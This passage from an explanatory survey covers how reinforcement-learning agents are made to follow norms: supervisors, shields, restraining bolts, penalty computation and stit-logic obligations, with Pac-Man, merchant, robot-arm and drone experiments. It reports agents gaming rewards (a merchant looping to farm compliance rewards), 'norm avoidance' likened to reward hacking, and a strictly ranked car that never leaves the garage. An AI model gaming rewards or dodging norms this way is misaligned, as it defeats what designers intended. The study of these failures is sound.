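A different norm does work, namely that the robot's distance from the office must never exceed the number of steps left. Going to the charger would put the robot three cells away with two steps left, so the supervisor would remove that move. The new norm replaces an achievement obligation with a maintenance obligation that a one-step filter can check. But someone has to work out the norm from the map, and it guarantees success only if the robot's moves never fail.

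A *shield* is a filter that does such calculations in advance. A program uses an LTL formula and a model of the environment to work out which actions could later lead to an unsafe state, and the shield blocks them. A shield could therefore protect the delivery deadline. But Neufeld notes that building one requires knowing how the environment behaves, whereas the supervisor needs little more than the current state. The supervisor also accepts new norms while the agent is running.

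### Planning with a learned model

The Pac-Man experiments are early results from a small game in which the agent observes every position exactly. Later work has applied defeasible deontic logic to automated vehicles in simulation and to planning. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, again including Governatori, combine this logic with a *world model*, a learned program that predicts what will happen after an action.

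In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The rules forbid pushing the cube into the centre cell unless a sign is green. When the sign turns yellow, the arm ought to push the cube to a yellow cell. The sign then turns green if the cube hasn't been in the centre before. Otherwise it turns red, and the arm has to stop.

The arm receives camera images and the position of its own joints, but not the position of the cube. At each step:

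1. The planner generates possible pushes and combines them into a tree of plans, each up to three pushes long.
2. The world model predicts the result of each push, and other trained programs estimate the cube's position from the prediction.
3. The legal rules determine which positions are illegal, and the planner removes any push that would lead to one.
4. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, then plans again.

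Waldner and colleagues call an agent that plans in this way *social*. They compare it with a *realistic* agent that ignores the law and a *deviant* one that treats each violation as a penalty, which it accepts if the move brings the cube sufficiently closer to its goal. Each agent had 400 attempts.

| Agent | Cube reached the goal | No part of the cube broke the ban on the centre |
|---|---|---|
| realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
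| deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The legal rules clearly change the arm's behaviour, but under the full set of rules the social agent still complied in only 64.7% of attempts. Most of the violations seem to come from errors in the cube's estimated position, since an otherwise identical agent with exact positions complied in 93% of attempts. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, enough to put the cube in the wrong cell. Adding a safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%.

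These errors also affected the contrary-to-duty rule, which is the chain "the cube ought not to be in the centre ⊗ it ought to leave the centre". The second duty came into force 129 times for the social agent, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so the arm had to make up for a violation that hadn't happened. When there was a real violation, Waldner and colleagues counted the attempt as a failure even if the cube left the centre at once, although under ⊗ the attempt would be compliant.

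A separate experiment changed the law during the task. At step 3 the sign turned white, and a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 attempts, usually because a green sign had permitted it. In 114 of these, the contrary-to-duty rule got it out of the centre by the next step.

Even the simple prohibition "the cube ought not to be in the centre" needed interpretation, because the formula doesn't specify which part of the cube it covers or whether it applies while the cube is moving. If it applies only to the cube's centre point, and only when the cube is at rest, the social agent's compliance rises from 65.5% to 97.8% of the same attempts.

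### Does looking ahead solve the deadline problem?

None of the robot arm's rules sets a deadline, so the experiment doesn't test this directly. But the delivery robot example shows that a planner of the same design could still miss one. The social agent returns the first lawful plan it finds that reaches its goal. If the delivery robot's goal is the charger, "go to cell 3" is such a plan, because it takes one step and breaks no rule, and the planner doesn't have to check what happens afterwards.

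Generating longer plans wouldn't be enough either, because the planner would remove the final step that makes the parcel late, but not the earlier step that made the delay inevitable. It would also need to test each action and keep it only if at least one predicted course of events after it meets the deadline. With three-step plans, this test would stop the robot from going to the charger.

Looking only three steps ahead would fail for a more distant deadline, however. Suppose the robot is nine cells from the office with ten steps left. If it moves one cell further away, it can no longer arrive in time, but no violation occurs within the next three steps. The planner would have to predict all ten steps. Planning already took Waldner and colleagues' system 12.5 seconds per action, compared with 17 milliseconds for each legal decision, and prediction errors would probably accumulate over longer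 plans.

The treatment of the yellow sign suggests a method that needs less computation. When the sign turns yellow, the cell that the cube ought to visit becomes the planner's new goal. If the duty to deliver a parcel replaced the robot's goal in the same way, the robot would go to the office before charging and arrive on time. But with parcels due at two offices, it would have to work out which order of visits meets both deadlines, which would again require planning as far as the later deadline.

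## Training agents on norms that depend on the past

A supervisor that filters actions doesn't change the agent's preferences, so the agent can still get into situations where every move breaks a rule. A group at the Vienna University of Technology has therefore tried to build norms into the training, so that the agent learns to avoid such situations. This is difficult because what an agent ought to do often depends on what it did earlier, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent chooses actions based only on the present state.

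### The same state, different duties

Suppose two people each promised to help a friend on Friday, and only the first did. On Saturday both are at the friend's door, and only the second owes an apology. If we describe their state only by where they are and what day it is, both have the same state. A policy gives the same action for the same state, so no policy makes just one of them apologise. A reward that depends only on the present state and action is also the same for both if they apologise.

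Norms like this are called non-Markovian because they depend on the past. A process has the *Markov property* when its future depends only on its present state. Deadlines cause the same problem, because a delivery robot in cell 1 at step 4 may have already delivered its parcel or may still owe it.

The problem disappears if the description of the state includes the missing fact, such as "has broken a promise". A status automaton adds such facts systematically. It is a small machine with a fixed list of statuses and rules for moving between them. An illustrative one for a promise could work like this:

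| Status | Event | New status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | you make a promise | promised | none |
| promised | you keep it | free | none |
| promised | it falls due and you haven't kept it | broken | c₁ |
| broken | you make amends | free | none |
| broken | the time for amends runs out | free | c₂ |

The agent then learns which action is best for each pair of a status and a state. On Saturday both people are at the door, but one has the status "free" and the other has the status "broken", so a policy can treat them differently. The automaton stores only the part of the past that affects the agent's duties.

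This makes the learning problem larger. Using a separate three-status automaton for each of ten norms multiplies the number of states by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although the agent may never reach most of them.

### Punishing what the supervisor forbids

The group's first training method did not use automata. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the normative supervisor to punish the agent instead of filtering its actions. The agent receives a punishment whenever the theorem prover derives that the action the agent chose is prohibited.

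The agent learns one set of Q-values for the game and another for compliance, an approach called *multi-objective* reinforcement learning. Neufeld combined the goals in two ways, by adding them with weights and by ranking compliance first. Neufeld tested both methods on a simplified version of Pac-Man, with norms that required the agent to be "benevolent" and defined what counts as benevolence. Both led to the same policy, which behaved like the vegan Pac-Man.

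The size of the punishment made no difference. This is expected if compliance ranks first, since even a tiny punishment then outweighs any score. In a weighted sum, a larger weight can make up for a smaller punishment.

But the supervisor's output was only yes or no. Suppose Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts, and it ought to stop if it eats one. Every move is forbidden and gets the same punishment, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that fulfils the secondary duty. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, acknowledges that the 2022 method can't handle contrary-to-duty obligations for this reason. The remedy is *violation counting*, which counts the violations an action involves in a given state, so that an action that breaks one norm ranks above an action that breaks two.

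Neufeld also replaced the repeated calls to the theorem prover with a "normative filter", a function built to return the same verdicts. This made training much faster.

Violation counting still evaluates one action in one state. It can compare breaking a promise with breaking it rudely, but a deadline the agent missed three steps ago affects the count only if the state includes that fact.

### Why rewarding compliance backfires

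The *restraining bolt*, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses automata. They named it after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. A designer writes formulas in LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end, such as a single game, and attaches a reward to each formula. A program turns each formula into an automaton that reaches a final state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula, and the agent then collects the reward.

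In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this can go wrong with conditional norms. In their small version of the merchant game, the merchant starts in a dangerous area and can collect ore from a rock and wood from a tree on its way to the market. It earns 50 points for collecting a resource and another 100 for bringing it to the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step where it complies. The discount factor is 0.9.

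- The merchant leaves the tree alone only if r is more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. The wood is worth 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, and taking it costs the merchant one step's reward for compliance.
- The merchant goes to the market only if r is less than about 60. Otherwise it does better by staying in the dangerous area for 15 steps, making hopeless attempts to escape. There is no tree there, so each of these steps counts as compliance.

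No value of r meets both conditions. In their experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles to collect more rewards for compliance.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their *normative* restraining bolt penalizes the agent when the run satisfies a formula that describes a violation. In the example, any penalty above 103.1 for taking wood is enough. The upper limit disappears because the merchant no longer earns anything by waiting.

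With t for the trigger, p for what the agent owes and d for the deadline, the formulas are:

| Norm | The agent violates it if |
|---|---|
| whenever t, it ought to be that p | F(t ∧ ¬p) |
| after t, achieve p before d | F(t ∧ (¬p U d)) |
| after t, maintain p until d | F(t ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |

The second formula means that the trigger occurs at some point and the deadline then arrives before the agent has achieved p. Someone who pays at the same step as the deadline is late under this formula but on time under Broersen and colleagues' deadline operator. LTL can't express obligations directly, so these formulas mark violations instead, as Anderson's Viol does, and each has a number attached.

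Once a formula of the form F(…) becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the run. An agent that had broken a rule once would then have no reason to avoid breaking it again. To prevent this, the automaton goes back to an earlier status after each violation. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the status just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. For the other two kinds, it returns to the initial status.

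### Three sets of norms for a merchant

The main experiments used a larger map, and each agent trained for 5,000 games. Without norms, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights any bandits who attack it.

| Norms | Penalties | What the trained merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| "pacifist": stay out of dangerous areas, and if attacked in one, hand over your goods | 5 for entering, 120 for not handing over the goods | crossed the one area it couldn't avoid, gave up its goods there and avoided the next area |
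| "environmentally friendly": don't take wood, unless you have none | 100 for taking wood, cancelled by a reward of 100 if it had none | took wood once |
| "early": after leaving home, reach the market before sunset | 50 for being late | took a shorter and less profitable route |

The pacifist norms show why each norm needs its own penalty. If we join both norms into a single formula for compliance, a merchant that enters a dangerous area makes the formula false whether or not it hands over its goods, so the secondary duty has no effect. With separate penalties, entering and handing over the goods incurs a penalty of 5, while entering and fighting incurs a penalty of 125, so failing to make amends counts as an additional wrong.

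However, the pacifist case doesn't test the agent's memory. The merchant has to hand over its goods because it is in a dangerous area and under attack, and both facts are part of the present state. Only the "early" norm depends on past events.

A duty to apologise the day after a breach would need a longer formula. The automaton for the promise can't provide the trigger, because it returns to its initial status after the breach. The formula for the secondary duty has to describe the whole sequence itself, for instance:

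F(promise ∧ (¬keep U (due ∧ (¬apologise U late))))

This is true of a run where you make a promise, miss the deadline for keeping it, and then miss the deadline for apologising. Its automaton has a status for "broken, no apology yet", so the method can represent duties that follow a violation, even though none of the merchant's norms required it to.

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. The right penalty size is hard to guess because it depends on how much the agent would gain from a violation and on when the penalty is applied.

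### What a penalty buys

In an illustrative example, an agent loses 4 units of reward at step 1 if it keeps a promise. If it breaks the promise, it receives a penalty c₁ at step 3. At step 5 it can either make amends and lose 1 unit, or refuse and receive a penalty c₂ > 1.

At step 5, an agent that has broken its promise makes amends, since 1 is less than c₂, so it loses c₁ + 1 in total. Without discounting, the agent keeps the promise if 4 < c₁ + 1, that is, if c₁ > 3.

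With a discount factor of 0.9, the later costs shrink. Seen from step 1, the penalty at step 3 is worth 0.9² × c₁ = 0.81c₁, and the cost of amends at step 5 is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The agent keeps the promise if

4 < 0.81c₁ + 0.6561

so c₁ has to be more than about 4.13. With c₁ = 3.5, an agent that doesn't discount keeps its promise and an agent that does discount breaks it, although the norms and penalties are the same. The longer the delay before the penalty, the larger it has to be.

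Increasing c₂ doesn't help, because the agent never incurs it, and c₂ affects only whether the agent makes amends. If c₁ were 0, the agent would make amends instead of keeping the promise, because it would lose 1 instead of 4. If an agent can absorb a penalty, the penalty gives it no further reason to comply.

One alternative is to rank the norms strictly above the reward. The agent first tries to keep its promises, then to make amends for any it can't keep, and uses the reward only to choose between options that are equally good on both counts. It keeps a promise whether doing so reduces the reward by 4 or by 4 million, so nobody has to choose c₁.

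### Computing the penalties from a ranking

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a training method in which a designer supplies the violation formulas and an order of priority. A program then computes penalties that make the agent behave as if the norms ranked strictly above the reward.

1. The program treats each norm as a separate goal, which is to have as few violations as possible.
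2. It computes all the policies that are best for some choice of penalties.
3. Among these, it selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the most important norm. It settles ties by the next norm, and so on, with the reward last.
4. It calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and that an agent will follow the ranking if it learns the best policy for these penalties. But the guarantee applies to the *discounted* number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations seven steps later count as about 0.96. Under this method, the two later violations are therefore better than the immediate one, which is odd for a strict ranking of norms.

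The method was tested on the merchant again. In the first case, the most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. The two conflict because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until the game ended. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the route through the second had more resources.

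The program computed penalties of 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though arriving on time is the more important norm, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to a norm's importance. Presumably a small penalty for lateness is enough because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, where it earns its reward.

For the pacifist norms, the computed penalties were 2.9 and 67.7. The values found by trial and error, 5 and 120, were higher than necessary.

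In the third case, the norms changed during a game. The ban on taking wood had a penalty of 88.1, and the exception for a merchant without wood came into force only at step 15. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then took no more. It needed no new training because it had learned separate Q-values for each norm and could add or drop a norm.

The computation takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies in step 2 grows exponentially with the number of states, and each automaton adds more states. Computing two penalties for the first case took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

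### When a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage

Faster computers wouldn't solve every problem with strict ranking, because a small difference in the risk of violating the top norm still outweighs everything else, including all the other norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every journey carries some risk of a collision.

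They replace the strict ranking with a score for whole policies. The score adds the average reward and the average compliance with each norm, all scaled to similar ranges. They multiply compliance with a level 1 norm by a number b, with a level 2 norm by b², and so on. A very large b gives a strict ranking. With b = 10, a big improvement in a less important norm can outweigh a slight decline in a more important one.

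A search program then tries out penalties between 50 and 5,000. For each set of norms, it ran 100 trials, trained five agents per trial and kept the penalties with the best score. This still takes a lot of computing time, because training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core. But the search doesn't require listing all the policies, so it works in environments too large for the 2025 method.

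The test was a version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and a maximum score of 1,795. Neural networks replaced the table of Q-values and received the statuses of the automata together with a description of the game. Neufeld and colleagues compared two standard algorithms. DQN estimates Q-values with a network, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. The norms included:

- *vegan*: don't eat ghosts.
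- *hungry*: eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- *penalty*: if you eat a ghost, stop for a turn.

*Hungry* is an achievement obligation with a deadline. It conflicts with *vegan* but has priority over it. An agent that follows both as well as possible eats exactly one ghost per game. The table shows averages over 20 agents that each played 10,000 games.

| Norms | Algorithm | *Hungry* violations per game | *Vegan* violations per game | Games won | Score |
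|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| *vegan* | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| *hungry* | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| *hungry*, *vegan*, *penalty* | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |

The PPO agents came very close to the ideal of one ghost per game, eating more than one in only 5.6% of games. In the last row, the agents almost always stopped after eating a ghost, so they had learned a deadline, a conflict and a contrary-to-duty norm together.

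The DQN agents did badly with *hungry* and *vegan* alone, missing the deadline in about 40% of games and winning few of them. They did much better when *penalty* was added, although adding it does not make the task logically easier. The failure therefore seems to come from the penalties and the training rather than the norms, and it shows that a correct formula guarantees little about what an agent learns from it.

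Neufeld and colleagues also varied b for a set of norms that permitted eating blue ghosts. Increasing b only marginally improved compliance with *hungry*, the more important norm, and greatly increased violations of the ban on eating other ghosts. This supports their objection to strict ranking, at least in a game where chance makes some violations unavoidable. But someone still has to choose b, which requires a value judgement about how many minor violations are as bad as one serious one.

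### Obligations of a whole policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, at Oregon State University, use stit logic to approach the same problem in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They treat each possible course of events in the agent's environment as a history in a tree, whose value is its total discounted reward. An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal policy guarantees p.

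This adapts Horty's definition to an environment with known probabilities. The content p can include a probability, such as "the chance of ever flying over the playground is at most 25%". To check whether an agent has a given obligation, a program finds the optimal policy, deletes every action the policy doesn't use, and tests whether p is true of what remains. This took 20 to 25 seconds for a model of a pole balancing on a cart, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions.

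On this definition, an agent's obligations come from its reward. If the reward is higher for shorter routes, and the shortest route to the hospital leads over a playground, then the agent ought to fly over the playground. The check shows designers which obligations a reward function gives an agent, but not whether those obligations are good.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test a contrary-to-duty obligation on a drone in high winds. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. A high reward at a checkpoint gives it a duty to be there at the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north instead, it has a secondary obligation to return to its starting point, with a probability of at least 0.6, and try again. An optimal drone never chooses to go north, so they force it north and check the secondary obligation from there.

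Forcing the violation is a simple way to find out how an agent would behave after one, but it doesn't make the norm depend on the past. The drone ought to go back because of where it is, and a drone that started in the northern cell would have the same duty. The violation is also bad luck, since the drone doesn't see to it that it slips.

Another of their examples does need a memory. The drone is allowed to fly over the playground if it has visited a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. The best policy that avoids the playground has an expected value of just under 120, while one that visits the checkpoint has less than 40, because a policy that depends only on the present cell can't switch to the shorter route after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that visiting the checkpoint would be the better option if the policy could switch. An automaton with the two statuses "inspected"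 and "not inspected" would let it do so.

### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

If the optimal policy doesn't meet a requirement, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust the policy without changing the reward function. In their drone example, the drone must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The optimal policy has an expected value of 142, but the drone almost never avoids the playground. Their best method alternates between small changes that raise the probability of avoiding the playground until it reaches 0.75 and small changes that raise the expected value until the probability drops below 0.75. The resulting policy has an expected value of almost 120. A method that pursues both aims equally at every step makes avoidance almost certain but lowers the expected value to below 110.

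They also compared their method with a shield on 24 random maps where the agent had to avoid valuable coins. An agent that trained behind the shield and learned only from the reward took no forbidden action. But without the shield, its policy's average probability of compliance was below 0.2. It had never learned to avoid the coins, because the shield had always stopped it. Combining the shield with their method raised this probability, but it levelled out below the required threshold.

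Makarova and Abbas (2025) developed a different method for the same task in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It starts with a policy that satisfies the requirement and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it considers only actions from which the probability of success is still high enough, and switches to one of them if this increases the expected reward. They prove that the method ends with a policy that meets the requirement and can't be improved by any single permissible switch.

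Such a policy may not be the best. The method found the best policy after two changes in a four-state model, but it got stuck on a worse one in a six-state model of a robot. Random switches helped it escape, but when the robot had to reach a goal without passing a hazard, the method found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The requirement concerns the probability of success from the start, but the method tests it from the state where it makes the switch. Suppose the requirement is at least a 50% chance of success. A robot has a 60% chance of reaching a junction and fails otherwise. At the junction, a safe action succeeds 90% of the time and a more profitable one 50% of the time. The safe action gives an overall chance of 54%, which meets the requirement. The profitable action passes the test at the junction but reduces the overall chance to 30%.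 Testing the overall chance after every switch would prevent this.

In Makarova and Abbas's logic, obligations are whatever an optimal policy guarantees, so they treat the requirement as the result of a second reward function that nobody has written down. The agent then maximises its own reward among the policies that are optimal for this unwritten function. Norms therefore rank strictly above reward, except that a probability threshold limits how much the norm can require. For example, a car can leave the garage if it only has to avoid collisions with a probability of 99.99%.

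### Advisers, and agents that avoid their norms

These methods all require someone to decide beforehand which norms apply. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), adds a way to decide this while the agent is learning. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, the learning agent is like Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a set of advisers acts as his conscience, Jiminy Cricket. The π in the name is the usual symbol for a policy.

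Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, and contributes arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Arguments can attack each other. For example, a medical emergency could be an argument against applying a speed limit, but the patient's arrival at hospital would defeat that argument, and the limit would apply again. A judging component determines which norms still apply and reports violations to the agent, which learns from them much as it does in Neufeld's method. Because writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data.

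Exceptions let an agent escape a norm by making it inapplicable. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, and the thesis compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer intended. The buyer avoids a norm in this way when she locks her gate so that the seller can't deliver and she owes nothing. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and tests them in settings that differ in whether the agent or an outside source defeats the norm, and in whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying.

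Penalties for violations make this problem harder to notice. An agent that is penalized only for breaking a promise can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises, by never making any, or by making the promise lapse. Rewarding compliance doesn't help, because a norm that doesn't apply counts as satisfied. A status automaton can record how a duty ended, so it could tell the three cases apart, but only if someone has decided which ways of ending a duty are acceptable. For example, declining to make a promise is normally acceptable, but locking the gate isn't.
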